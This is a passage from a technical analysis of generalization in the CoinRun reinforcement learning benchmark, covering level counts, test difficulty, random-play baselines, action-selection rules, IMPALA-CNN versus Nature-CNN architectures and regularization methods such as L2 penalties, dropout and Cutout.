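The final scores don't show why training on more levels reduces overfitting. When the level count goes from 500 to 4,000, the agent gets eight times as many levels but repeats each one only an eighth as often. More variety could improve its general skill, or less repetition could prevent it from memorizing levels, and the scores combine the two effects.

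Other experiments suggest that both can matter. In *Rogue-Gym* (2019), which used a dungeon game, agents trained on 10 or 20 dungeons got worse on new dungeons as training went on. With 40 dungeons, the baseline agent's test score stayed about constant. Repeating a few levels too often can therefore make agents worse on new ones, and the CoinRun agents with the smallest training sets may have played better on new levels earlier in training. If so, stopping them earlier would have reduced the advantage of the larger sets.

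*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* supports the idea that variety helps agents generalize. Its agents learned from fixed recordings of play instead of playing the game themselves. More varied recordings improved their results in new environments, while just adding more recordings did not. But learning from recordings is quite different from PPO, so this finding may not carry over to CoinRun.

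A direct test in CoinRun would compare agents after the same amount of practice per level. An agent with 500 levels reaches 64,000 timesteps per level after 32 million timesteps, while an agent with 4,000 levels needs the full 256 million. If the agent with 500 levels did better on new levels after 32 million timesteps than at the end of training, the later repetition must have hurt it. If its test score kept rising until the end, repetition was still useful and having too few levels was the main problem.

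## How test difficulty, action choice and chance affect the gap

Cobbe and colleagues published two sets of test scores for their main experiment. The scores in the December 2018 version come from hard levels, and those in the ICML version come from levels of mixed difficulty. The training scores in the two versions match to two decimal places, so the researchers almost certainly retested the same agents rather than training new ones.

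### Two tables for one experiment

The choice of test levels greatly changes the size of the gap. IMPALA-CNN, in the last row, is the deeper network that Cobbe and colleagues also tried.

| Network and level count | Training success (%) | Hard test, December 2018 (%) | Mixed test, ICML (%) | Gap with hard test (points) | Gap with mixed test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature-CNN, 100 | 99.45 | 30.46 | 66.79 | 68.99 | 32.66 |
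| Nature-CNN, 16,000 | 89.24 | 70.25 | 87.58 | 18.99 | 1.66 |
| Nature-CNN, unbounded | 90.87 | 77.16 | 90.04 | 13.71 | 0.83 |
| IMPALA-CNN, unbounded | 98.11 | 95.51 | 98.29 | 2.60 | −0.18 |

After training on 100 levels, the baseline agents got the coin in two thirds of episodes on mixed new levels but in less than a third on hard ones. The choice of test affects the conclusion even more with 16,000 training levels, where the gap is 19 points on hard levels, which looks like serious overfitting, and 1.7 points on mixed levels, which is almost nothing.

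The gap measures overfitting only if the training and test levels come from the same distribution. In the December test, the new levels were also harder on average. Readers could not tell this from OpenAI's announcement, in which Cobbe and colleagues described the test levels only as "never-before-seen".

### Separating difficulty from overfitting

The unbounded agents had no fixed set of levels to memorize, so their gap shows how much of the December gap is not due to overfitting. For the baseline network, it was 13.7 points. Replacing the hard test with the mixed one removes 12.9 of those points. The other 0.8 is the difference between training and test scores that remains in the ICML version.

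The corresponding gap for IMPALA-CNN was only 2.6 points. This deeper network played the same hard levels almost as well as the others.

Moving from mixed to hard test levels lowered scores by 36.3 points for agents trained on 100 levels, 17.3 points for those trained on 16,000 and 12.9 points for those trained on unbounded levels. Subtracting a fixed 13.7 points from every December gap would therefore not correct for difficulty. For the agents trained on 100 levels, it would leave a gap of 55.3 points, compared with 32.7 on the mixed test.

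One likely reason is that hard levels give an agent more chances to fail. Suppose an agent gets through each section of a level with probability $q$, independently of the other sections, so it finishes $n$ sections with probability $q^n$. With $q = 0.99$, it finishes 97% of three-section levels and 94% of six-section levels. With $q = 0.85$, it finishes 61% and 38%. Doubling the length therefore lowers the weaker agent's success rate much more. Real sections aren't independent or equally hard, but the same effect would make a hard test lower a poorly trained agent's score more than a well-trained agent's.

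### What the two tests imply about easier levels

Together, the two tests also give an estimate that neither version of the paper contains: the success rate on levels of difficulty 1 and 2. Let $H$ be the success rate on hard levels, $E$ the average success rate on the two easier difficulties, and $M$ the success rate on the mixed test. If each difficulty makes up a third of the mixed test, then

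$$M = \frac{H + 2E}{3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E = \frac{3M - H}{2}$$

For the baseline agents with 100 levels, $E = (3 \times 66.79 - 30.46)/2 \approx 85.0$. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Network and level count | Hard levels (%) | Easier levels, estimated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nature-CNN, 100 | 30.5 | 85.0 |
| Nature-CNN, 16,000 | 70.3 | 96.2 |
| Nature-CNN, unbounded | 77.2 | 96.5 |
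| IMPALA-CNN, unbounded | 95.5 | 99.7 |

Equal weights are reasonable because the generator picks each difficulty with the same probability. The estimate also assumes that "high difficulty" means difficulty 3 only and that the two tests differed in nothing else. The unbounded agents allow a rough check, because their training levels were also effectively new. Using their training score for $M$ gives 97.7% instead of 96.5%, so the estimates may be off by about a percentage point.

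Agents trained on only 100 levels played fairly well on easier levels, scoring 11.5 points below agents trained on an unbounded set of levels. The gap was much larger on hard levels, at 46.7 points.

Agents trained on 16,000 levels nearly matched the unbounded agents on easier levels but were still 6.9 points behind on hard ones, a difference of about eight standard errors based on the spread between repeats. On the mixed test the difference was only 2.5 points, because that test includes easier levels, where there was almost nothing left to gain. The hard test is therefore better evidence that 16,000 levels were not quite enough, as long as the comparison is with the unbounded agents on the same test.

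The scores also put limits on the gap between hard training levels and hard test levels, which Cobbe and colleagues did not report:

- **With 100 levels,** the agents failed in only 0.55% of training episodes. Even if every failure was on a hard level, they succeeded in about 98.3% of episodes on hard training levels. The gap on hard levels was therefore between 68 and 70 points, so the December figure of 69 is about right if it is taken to describe hard levels alone.
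- **With 16,000 levels,** the gap on hard levels was at most three times the mixed gap, or 5 points, unless the agents did better on new easy levels than on familiar ones. At least 14 of the 19 points in the December gap therefore came from difficulty.

### Which test the public code runs

The instructions for the code that Cobbe and colleagues released still describe the December test. The command for testing an agent draws new levels "from the set of all high difficulty levels", while the command for measuring training success uses the agent's own training set, which includes all difficulties. The gap between the two results therefore includes the effect of harder test levels, as it did in December. OpenAI has archived the code and doesn't expect to update it.

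Later papers can therefore cite the ICML version and still report scores that aren't comparable with its table. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (Igl, Ciosek and colleagues, 2019) tested only on the highest difficulty, and *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) also tested on harder levels. A score of 70% in such a paper could mean much better play than 70% in the ICML table. Comparisons between methods within the paper are still fair, because every agent takes the same test.

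### How well random play does

Success rates also need a lower reference point. The *random floor* is the success rate of an agent that picks each action with equal probability, measured on the same levels as the trained agent. In CoinRun it is above zero, because such an agent sometimes reaches the coin on easy levels.

Keshari measured this floor in September 2026 for eight Procgen games, including the revised CoinRun, in which the coin is worth 10 points. For each game, Keshari trained six agents in the benchmark's easy mode, three with each of two networks. The CoinRun agents are those mentioned earlier, whose gap was close to zero after only 8 million timesteps of training. Each agent played 384 episodes on its training levels and 384 on 100 new levels, and the random player played the same selection of levels.

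On the CoinRun test levels, random play scored 3.28 points, so it reached the coin in about 33% of episodes. The trained agents averaged 5.72 points. They had learned something, but random play would have earned more than half of that score.

The floor, the score from random play, can also differ between the training and test levels. In Keshari's experiment it was 2.94 on the training levels and a little higher on the test levels, so the test levels may have been slightly easier. The trained agents scored almost the same on both sets, but they beat random play by 2.80 points on the training levels and 2.44 on the test levels. A difference in difficulty could therefore hide a small gap. However, the two floors are close enough that the difference could easily be chance.

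### Sampling actions or taking the likeliest one

A trained policy gives a probability for each action, and the experimenter has to choose how the agent picks from these during the test. *Sampling* picks an action at random according to the probabilities, as PPO does during training. *Greedy* selection always takes the most probable action. If one action has a probability of 99%, the two rules lead to nearly the same play. If a step to the right has 40% and a jump to the right has 35%, a greedy agent never jumps in that situation, while a sampling agent jumps to the right 35% of the time.

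Keshari tested the same CoinRun agents both ways. With sampling they scored 5.72, and with greedy selection 3.57, which the experiment could not distinguish from random play. The two networks differed considerably:

| Rule and agents | Score on CoinRun test levels (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Random play | 3.28 |
| Sampling, all six agents | 5.72 |
| Greedy, all six agents | 3.57 |
| Sampling, IMPALA network only | 6.35 |
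| Greedy, IMPALA network only | 4.81 |
| Sampling, second network only | 5.10 |
| Greedy, second network only | 2.34 |

Keshari suggests that a greedy agent may repeat a failing behaviour when random variation would eventually free it. Suppose the character is standing against a wall, nothing else in the picture moves, and the policy gives jumping only a 10% chance at each timestep. A greedy agent without memory keeps pushing against the wall until time runs out. An agent that samples its actions has a $1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%$ chance of jumping at least once in the next 50 timesteps.

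Another possible cause is that Procgen offers 15 actions in every game, but only nine have distinct effects in CoinRun. If two actions with the same effect have probabilities of 30% each and a different action has 40%, greedy selection picks the 40% action, even though the other effect has a total probability of 60%. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. That changed the kind of action chosen on 61% of timesteps, but the score fell further, from 3.57 to 2.71. Split probabilities therefore don't seem to explain the poor greedy scores, though the test isn't conclusive because some actions are equivalent only in certain situations.

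Greedy selection can raise or lower test scores depending on the game, so no single correction can convert scores from one selection rule to the other. In Fruitbot, another Procgen game, it raised the average test score from 22.9 to 25.8. In Miner, it lowered the score from 5.9 to 0.6, about half of what random play achieved.

The rule for choosing actions can also change the gap. In Heist, a game about collecting keys to open locks, the gap was 1.54 points with sampling and 0.71 with greedy selection. The greedy agents did worse than random play on both the training and test levels, so their smaller gap doesn't indicate better generalization. In CoinRun, the gaps were 0.02 with sampling and 0.19 with greedy selection, too close to tell apart.

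Keshari examined the public code of twelve earlier Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025 to find out which rule researchers normally use to choose actions in tests. Eleven tested agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled actions for agents trained with methods like PPO. In nine of them, the test code did not specify a rule, so the program sampled by default. Six also reported running averages from tests during training instead of testing the final agent. Keshari does not conclude that any published score is wrong, since each project treated its training and test levels the same way.

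Cobbe and colleagues don't say in the ICML version which rule they used for CoinRun. It probably mattered less for their agents, which trained for much longer and succeeded in around 90% or more of their training episodes. But if an agent is confident in its actions on familiar levels and not on new ones, the rule would affect the test score more than the training score, and so change the gap.

### Reading a 67% score against the floor

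The random floor matters most for the agents that trained on 100 levels and succeeded in 66.79% of test episodes. On its own, that figure suggests that they had mastered two thirds of what the game requires. If random play reaches the coin in a fraction $F$ of episodes, a better measure of skill is how far the success rate $S$ lies between random and perfect play:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{S - F}{1 - F}$$

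With $F = 0.328$, a success rate of 66.79% on new levels comes to about 0.51, about halfway from random to perfect play. The same agents' success rate of 99.45% on training levels comes to 0.99. So on new levels they kept about half of their advantage over random play, rather than the two thirds you would get from the raw success rates. If the floor is equal on both sets of levels, subtracting it from both success rates leaves the gap at 32.7 points.

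*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* reports that a policy trained with its observations masked out still scored 5 out of 10 on CoinRun. It presumably learned which mixture of running and jumping works most often. Measured from this floor of 50%, the success rate of 66.79% is only a third of the way to perfect play.

However, both floors come from the revised game and may not hold for the original. The revised CoinRun no longer paints the character's speed into the picture, which makes the game much harder for a trained agent but doesn't affect a random player. Differences in the levels and actions matter more to the floors. Keshari used the easy mode of a different generator, and choosing randomly among 15 actions produces a different mix of steps and jumps than choosing randomly among the original seven.

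The 33% floor is even less suitable for the December 2018 test, because all the levels there are hard and random play would almost certainly succeed much less often on them. The score of 30.46% for agents trained on 100 levels therefore doesn't show that they did worse than chance. The original code includes an example of a random player, so measuring the floor on both kinds of test level would take little work.

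## How a deeper network reduced the number of levels needed

The number of levels an agent needs depends on its network as well as the game. Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment with a deeper network, IMPALA-CNN, keeping the algorithm, level counts and amount of play the same. After training on 2,000 levels, agents with this network did better on new levels than baseline agents trained on 16,000.

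The network comes from IMPALA, a system for spreading reinforcement learning over many machines. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) built it at DeepMind to train one agent on many tasks at once. Cobbe and colleagues used only the network and continued to train with PPO.

### The layers of the two networks

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called *filters*, over a picture. At each position, it multiplies the filter's weights by the values underneath and adds up the results. The sums from each filter form a new grid, or *channel*, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The *stride* is how many pixels the filter moves at a time, so a stride of 4 makes the new grid about a quarter as wide and high. Later layers apply their own filters to the channels of earlier ones. At the end, a *dense layer* connects every remaining value to each of its outputs, and the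 network uses those outputs to calculate the action probabilities and the value estimate.

Nature-CNN shrinks the picture quickly, with three convolutional layers whose filters are 8, 4 and 3 pixels wide. IMPALA-CNN has three sequences of layers, each starting with a convolutional layer whose filters are 3 pixels wide. Max pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small patch, which halves the width and height. Two *residual blocks* follow, each with two more convolutional layers. Each sequence therefore has five convolutional layers, for a total of 15.

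The file *models.py* in Baselines, OpenAI's public code library, defines both networks. For CoinRun's pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, the layer sizes and parameter counts (the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts) work out as follows:

| Network | Stage | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature-CNN | 8×8 filters, stride 4 | 15×15, 32 channels | 6,176 |
| Nature-CNN | 4×4 filters, stride 2 | 6×6, 64 channels | 32,832 |
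| Nature-CNN | 3×3 filters, stride 1 | 4×4, 64 channels | 36,928 |
| Nature-CNN | Dense layer | 512 values | 524,800 |
| IMPALA-CNN | First sequence | 32×32, 16 channels | 9,728 |
| IMPALA-CNN | Second sequence | 16×16, 32 channels | 41,632 |
| IMPALA-CNN | Third sequence | 8×8, 32 channels | 46,240 |
| IMPALA-CNN | Dense layer | 256 values | 524,544 |

The baseline has about 601,000 parameters in total and IMPALA-CNN about 622,000, in line with the counts that Song and colleagues give. IMPALA-CNN is much deeper than the baseline but has less than 4% more parameters. The original version in Espeholt and colleagues' paper had 1.6 million, but the count depends on the image size and on any memory unit after the convolutional layers, which the CoinRun agents did not have.

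IMPALA-CNN needs about eight times as many multiplications per picture as Nature-CNN, because many of its filters run over large grids. So although both networks trained on the same amount of play, IMPALA-CNN used more computation.

### What a residual connection does

An ordinary layer replaces its input with something new. A residual block calculates a change to its input and then adds the input back:

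$$y = x + F(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $F(x)$ is the result of the block's two convolutional layers, and $y$ is the output. If the weights in $F$ are close to zero, the block passes its input on almost unchanged, so adding a block need not make the network worse.

The addition also makes deep networks easier to train. PPO adjusts early layers according to how much a small change in them would affect the final output, and that effect can fade over many layers. Treating $x$ as a single number, the effect of one block is

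$$\frac{dy}{dx} = 1 + F'(x)$$

Suppose $F'(x)$ is 0.1 in each of IMPALA-CNN's six residual blocks. Without the added input, these derivatives would multiply to $0.1^6$, or one millionth, and the first layers would hardly learn. Adding the input raises each block's derivative to 1.1, so the product is $1.1^6 \approx 1.8$.

### Results on the nine training sets

The last column of this table shows how much higher IMPALA-CNN scored than Nature-CNN on unseen levels. All scores come from the ICML version and are averages over five repeats.

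| Level count | Success on training levels (%) | Success on unseen levels (%) | Gap (points) | Lead over Nature-CNN (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 | −0.21 |
| 500 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 | 9.71 |
| 1,000 | 97.71 | 84.84 | 12.87 | 12.33 |
| 2,000 | 97.82 | 90.92 | 6.90 | 15.32 |
| 4,000 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 | 17.52 |
| 8,000 | 98.13 | 97.29 | 0.84 | 13.27 |
| 12,000 | 98.14 | 97.51 | 0.63 | 11.10 |
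| 16,000 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 | 10.19 |
| Unbounded | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.18 | 8.25 |

With 100 training levels, the deeper network, IMPALA-CNN, had no advantage. Both networks learned those levels almost perfectly and failed on a third of the new ones. The baseline scored 0.2 points higher on new levels, which could easily be chance given a standard error of about one point. This result contradicts Cobbe and colleagues' statement that IMPALA-CNN did better on new levels with every training set.

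The IMPALA agents' lead over the baseline agents was already almost 10 percentage points with 500 training levels, and it peaked at 17.5 points with 4,000. With 4,000 levels, the IMPALA agents failed in 4% of episodes on new levels and the baseline agents failed in 22%. The lead shrank with more training levels because the IMPALA agents had little room left to improve.

The two networks also benefited from extra levels at different stages. Going from 100 to 500 levels added 13.7 points to the IMPALA agents' test score, but only 3.8 to the baseline's. Going from 4,000 levels to an unlimited supply added only 2.4 points for the IMPALA agents, while the baseline agents made some of their fastest progress beyond 4,000 levels. The number of levels worth building therefore depends on which network is being trained.

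IMPALA-CNN's gap shrank, almost entirely because the agents got better at new levels. Between 100 and 16,000 training levels, the test score rose by 31.2 points and the training score fell by only 1.3, narrowing the gap by 32.5 points. With the baseline network, about a third of the reduction came from worse play on the training levels. The deeper network apparently had enough general skill to play thousands of levels well without much practice on each.

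### How many levels the deeper network saved

The baseline agents scored 87.58% on new levels after training on 16,000. The IMPALA agents passed that score somewhere between 1,000 levels (84.84%) and 2,000 levels (90.92%). If the score rises evenly as the level count doubles, the crossing point is

$$n = 1{,}000 \times 2^{\frac{87.58 - 84.84}{90.92 - 84.84}} = 1{,}000 \times 2^{0.45} \approx 1{,}370$$

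A straight line between the two points gives 1,450 instead, so the number needed is roughly 1,400 levels, about an eleventh of 16,000. Given the spread between repeats, anything from about 1,100 to 1,600 is plausible.

The deeper network overfits more with 1,400 training levels than the baseline does with 16,000. The gap between its training and test scores is about 10 points, compared with 1.7 for the baseline. It reaches the same test score because it plays better in general. With unlimited levels, it succeeds in 98.3% of episodes, compared with 90.0% for the baseline.

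Comparing each network with its own score on unlimited levels separates overfitting from general skill. Baseline agents trained on 16,000 levels scored 2.5 points below their unlimited-level score, and IMPALA agents trained on 4,000 levels scored 2.4 points below theirs. By this measure, the deeper network needed a quarter as many levels rather than an eleventh. This smaller saving is the better estimate of how much the network reduced overfitting, though the larger one matters to someone who just wants an agent that plays well.

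### IMPALA-Large and diminishing returns

Cobbe and colleagues also tried several larger networks. The best was IMPALA-Large, which they describe as having five residual blocks instead of three, with twice as many channels in each layer. They evidently use "blocks" to mean whole sequences, since IMPALA-CNN has six residual blocks in the narrower sense. Five sequences would also give 25 convolutional layers and about 824,000 parameters, which fits the 823,000 that Song and colleagues report.

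IMPALA-Large did better than IMPALA-CNN both on 500 levels and on the unbounded set, though Cobbe and colleagues show this only in learning curves from three runs each. They saw diminishing returns from even larger networks, which could also take much longer to train. They still expected that larger networks could generalize better, but left the question to later work.

Song and colleagues trained much larger networks, designed for classifying photographs, on 100 CoinRun levels. Getting the coin was worth 10 points, and they rounded scores to the nearest half point. Nearly all the networks scored 10 on the training levels. On new levels, the best network, Inception-ResNet-v2, scored 6.5, and a version of IMPALA-Large scored 5.5. Three ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5, so tripling the depth did not improve the score.

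Residual connections don't seem to be essential either. Inception-v4, which has none, scored 6.0, although VGG-16, another deep network without them, scored only 3.0. The choice of network can evidently matter even with 100 levels, although Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN tied. But no network came close to eliminating the gap with so few levels.

### Which part of the IMPALA network matters

More recent research has focused on the dense layer, which holds 84% of the parameters in IMPALA-CNN. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, discovered its importance by accident while testing a method that removes weights during training. A programming mistake removed nearly all the weights from this layer and none from the others, but the agent still played well.

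Their modified network, Impoola-CNN, replaces each channel of the last convolutional layer with its average. The dense layer then receives 32 numbers, one per channel, instead of 2,048 (64 values in each of 32 channels). In the double-width version the researchers used most, this reduces the network from 1.44 million parameters to 409,000.

The Impoola and IMPALA networks trained on 200 levels from each of the 16 Procgen games for 25 million timesteps. The largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on new levels than the largest IMPALA network and had 35% fewer parameters.

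CoinRun was an exception, where the original IMPALA network did better, especially early in training, although its learning curve also showed signs of overfitting. Averaging discards information about where things are in the picture. That position is a useful clue in CoinRun because the picture is always centred on the character, so a pit just ahead appears in about the same place each time. It is less useful in a game like Bigfish, where the player's fish moves around the picture and the same situation can appear anywhere.

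The advantage did not last in Procgen's hard mode, with 1,000 levels and 100 million timesteps, where Impoola-CNN finished ahead in the games with centred pictures too. Trumpp and colleagues suggest that relying on exact positions helps at first but later encourages overfitting. They publish the CoinRun results only as curves, so the size of the difference is hard to determine.

In *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar and Castro (2025) independently reached a similar view of the dense layer. They trained agents on Atari games with a different algorithm, Rainbow, and found that making every layer of an IMPALA network four times as wide made the agents worse. Widening only the dense layer, to reach the same number of parameters, hurt performance about as much. Averaging the channels fixed the problem. However, most of their scores come from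 the games the agents trained on, so the results show that the dense layer can hinder learning but don't establish that it causes overfitting.

A later study gives more direct evidence on overfitting. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, compared several changes to the IMPALA network across the Procgen games:

- **Fewer outputs from the dense layer.** Reducing them from 256 to 50 lowered the training scores but raised the test scores, as a method against overfitting should.
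- **A fourth sequence.** This did best of the three changes. It adds depth, but it also halves the width and height of the last channels once more, so the dense layer receives fewer numbers.
- **Larger filters.** Filters 5 pixels wide let each value depend on a larger area of the picture, but they made the agents worse at the standard picture size. The original network can already take in the whole picture, so it had little to gain.

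Averaging the channels still gave the best overall results. Trumpp and colleagues suspect that the fourth sequence helped mainly by shrinking the dense layer. If so, the two additional sequences in IMPALA-Large may have helped for the same reason. They reduce each of the last channels to 2 by 2 values, which leaves a dense layer with about 66,000 parameters, an eighth as many as IMPALA-CNN's. Cobbe and colleagues changed depth, width and the dense layer at once, so we can't tell from their results which change helped.

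The 2026 study mainly examined higher-resolution images, which made little difference in CoinRun. The researchers think this is because 64 by 64 pixels already show the game's obstacles clearly enough.

More elaborate networks don't always help. Keshari's second network, a version of IMPALA that also combined the outputs of all three sequences before the dense layer, scored lower than the ordinary IMPALA network on new CoinRun levels, though each network had only three short training runs.

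IMPALA-CNN must have done so much better than Nature-CNN mainly because of its convolutional layers, since the two networks' dense layers have almost the same number of parameters. IMPALA-CNN has more convolutional layers, with smaller filters, max pooling and residual connections. Cobbe and colleagues did not test these features separately.

### Why the authors compared methods on 500 levels

Researchers can compare networks in CoinRun by how fast they learn on an unbounded set of levels, or by how well they play new levels after training on a fixed set. IMPALA-CNN was clearly better on both measures. Cobbe and colleagues preferred to use a fixed set because a network that learns faster on endless new levels does not necessarily generalize better.

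Cobbe and colleagues explain in the announcement that they chose 500 levels because the baseline agents struggle with so few. This size is useful because it leaves a better method plenty of room to show an improvement. IMPALA agents trained on 500 levels failed in about 20% of episodes on new levels, compared with under 2% after unbounded training. With 16,000 levels the gap was only 0.3 points, so there was almost no overfitting left to reduce. A set of 100 levels would have left even more room, but two networks that performed very differently on every larger set performed about the same on that one.

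A ranking on 500 levels may not hold for other level counts. IMPALA-CNN beat the other network with 500 training levels but not with 100, and its lead was larger with 4,000.

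## What regularization achieved with 500 training levels

More training levels and a deeper network both helped agents play new levels. Researchers can also try to reduce overfitting by changing how the agent trains while keeping the levels and network fixed, which is called *regularization*. By 2018 it was standard in image recognition but rare in reinforcement learning. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that researchers who tested agents on their training levels couldn't see overfitting, and so saw no benefit from reducing it. *Dropout* is a common form of regularization that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but according to *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the papers on the game-playing systems AlphaGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five don't mention it.

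Cobbe and colleagues tried six methods on the same 500 levels with IMPALA-CNN, running each setting three times. As their main experiment shows, this left plenty of room for improvement, especially on hard levels:

| IMPALA-CNN without extra regularization | Mixed test (%) | Hard test, December 2018 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 levels | 80.25 | 54.84 |
| 1,000 levels | 84.84 | 66.41 |
| Unbounded | 98.29 | 95.51 |

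The agents trained on 500 levels scored 18 points lower on the mixed test and 41 points lower on the hard test than the agents trained on unbounded levels. If the agents had used Nature-CNN, more of the failures would have come from the network's limits. Cobbe and colleagues report similar patterns with other networks.

In the middle row, doubling the number of training levels from 500 to 1,000 added 4.6 points on the mixed test and 11.6 on the hard test, so a method that adds that much helps about as much as 500 extra levels.

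### Penalizing large weights

An *L2 penalty*, also called weight decay, makes large weights costly. PPO normally adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise an objective $L(\theta)$. With the penalty, it raises

$$L(\theta) - \frac{w}{2}\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. In plain gradient ascent with learning rate $\alpha$, each update becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \alpha w)\,\theta + \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

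The penalty shrinks each weight slightly at every update, so a weight stays large only if the training data keep pushing it up. The usual argument for the penalty is that a network needs large weights to react strongly to small details, such as a pattern that occurs in only one level.

Cobbe and colleagues tried values of $w$ from 0 to 0.00025 and found 0.0001 the most effective. Even this small penalty can noticeably shrink weights that matter little to play, because they used the Adam optimizer, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. This lets a small but steady gradient have a much larger effect than it would under plain gradient ascent. With plain gradient ascent and a learning rate of 0.0005, the penalty would shrink a weight that received no other gradient by only about 0.5% over the 94,000 updates of a training run.

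### Switching off parts of the network

Dropout sets each value in a layer to zero with probability $p$ during training. In the usual version, a value $h_i$ becomes

$$\tilde{h}_i = \frac{m_i}{1-p}\,h_i$$

where the *mask* $m_i$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. Dividing by $1-p$ keeps the average of each value the same. With $p = 0.1$, dropout switches off about 26 of the 256 outputs of IMPALA-CNN's dense layer at a time. The network can't rely on any single one of them, so it has to spread what it learns over many.

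Cobbe and colleagues tried dropout probabilities from 0 to 0.25, and 0.1 worked best. They trained the agents with dropout for 512 million timesteps instead of 256 million, because these agents took longer to reach their final performance. Dropout reduced the gap noticeably, but less than the L2 penalty did.

Mild dropout also worked best in *The Role of Deep Learning Regularizations on Actors in Offline RL* (2024), which compared regularizers for agents that learn from recorded data. Dropout helped only at rates below 0.3, and 0.1 was the best rate tested. Those experiments tested agents on simulated control tasks, though, not on new game levels.

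### Covering parts of the picture

*Data augmentation* alters the training pictures without changing what the agent should do. Cobbe and colleagues adapted Cutout, which hides part of each picture. Their version places several rectangles of different sizes over the picture, each filled with a random colour.

An agent might learn to jump when it sees a certain background pattern, because the pattern appears just before a pit in one training level. If a rectangle often hides that pattern, the agent does better by responding to the pit. A rectangle can also hide the pit, which makes some pictures harder to read.

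Data augmentation with rectangles significantly improved play on new levels. Cobbe and colleagues don't report comparing different numbers or sizes of rectangles, so it isn't clear whether their version was close to the best possible. They expected other kinds of augmentation to work about as well, and the best choice to depend on the game.

### Normalizing values within a batch

*Batch normalization* rescales the values inside a network. For a value $x$ in some channel, it calculates the mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$ of that channel over the current batch of pictures, and then

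$$y = a\,\frac{x - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + c}} + b$$

where $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers that the network learns. Engineers mainly use it to make deep networks easier to train. It also has a regularizing effect, because the result for one picture depends slightly on which other pictures are in the batch. The same picture therefore gives slightly different values each time, which makes its exact details harder to memorize.

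Cobbe and colleagues added batch normalization after every convolutional layer. They used the statistics of the current batch during training and a moving average of earlier statistics during tests, so the network's output for a test image did not depend on the other images in its batch. They describe the improvement on new levels as significant.

### Making the actions more random

The remaining two methods add randomness to the agent's behaviour. With *epsilon-greedy* action selection, the program replaces the agent's chosen action with a random one with probability $\epsilon$ at each timestep. (This $\epsilon$ has nothing to do with the clipping range in PPO.) If all seven actions are equally likely as replacements, the character carries out action $a$ with probability

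$$(1-\epsilon)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \frac{\epsilon}{7}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the chance of 100 timesteps without a replacement is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000, so an agent can't rely on a memorized sequence of button presses.

The other method raises the entropy bonus, the incentive for varied choices that PPO already includes at a strength of 0.01. A simplified case shows what this does. Suppose there are only two actions, and one is better by 0.05. If $k$ is the strength of the bonus, the objective is highest when the ratio of their probabilities is

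$$\frac{\pi(\text{better})}{\pi(\text{worse})} = e^{0.05/k}$$

The better action gets a probability of 99.3% with $k = 0.01$, but only 73% with $k = 0.05$. Where a mistake would be fatal, the difference between the actions is much larger, so the agent still chooses the better one almost every time. Epsilon-greedy selection ignores the size of this difference and can send the character into a pit at any moment.

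Cobbe and colleagues found that both methods improved play on new levels by about the same amount, and more than any of the other four did. This is surprising because sticky actions and random starting positions often failed to prevent memorization in the maze experiments by Zhang and colleagues. One possible explanation is that a random action in CoinRun can leave the character on a ledge or in mid-air where it would not otherwise have been, so the agent has to recover from many more situations even though the number of levels stays the same. Cobbe and colleagues expected a smaller benefit in games that already contain a lot of randomness.

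### How reliable the ranking is

Cobbe and colleagues show the effects only in plots, without printing the scores. The table therefore gives their descriptions from the December 2018 version and OpenAI's announcement instead of numbers:

| Method | Settings tried | Best setting | Timesteps (millions) | Effect on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | 0 to 0.00025 | 0.0001 | 256 | Noticeable |
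| Dropout | 0 to 0.25 | 0.1 | 512 | Noticeable, but smaller than L2 |
| Modified Cutout | One version | n/a | Probably 256 | Significant |
| Batch normalization | With or without | With | Probably 256 | Significant |
| Epsilon-greedy | Several values of $\epsilon$ | Not stated | 512 | Largest, similar to entropy bonus |
| Larger entropy bonus | Several values | Not stated | 512 | Largest, similar to epsilon-greedy |

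The different training lengths make the ranking less certain. The two methods that add random actions ranked higher, but their agents also trained twice as long as the agents with an L2 penalty. Cobbe and colleagues trained them longer because learning is slower with random actions, but the L2 agents might also have improved with another 256 million timesteps.

In the December 2018 version, Cobbe and colleagues say that the baseline agent began to overfit at around 200 million timesteps, and that stopping it early would slightly improve its final test score. By then it had trained for about 400,000 timesteps on each level. Training longer on the same 500 levels therefore made this agent slightly worse on new ones, which partly answers the earlier question of whether too much repetition is harmful.

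Cobbe and colleagues fairly compared the agents trained with random actions to a baseline trained for the same 512 million timesteps, but the baseline had passed its peak by then. Measuring the gain from random actions against that peak would probably make it only a little smaller, because the researchers expected early stopping to help only slightly.

Longer training can't fully explain the ranking, because the dropout agents also trained for 512 million timesteps but improved less than the L2 agents did in half that time. The advantage of random actions is probably real, but measuring its size would require equal training lengths. Ideally, the researchers would test every agent regularly on a separate set of new levels, stop training it when its score peaks, and use other levels for the final test.

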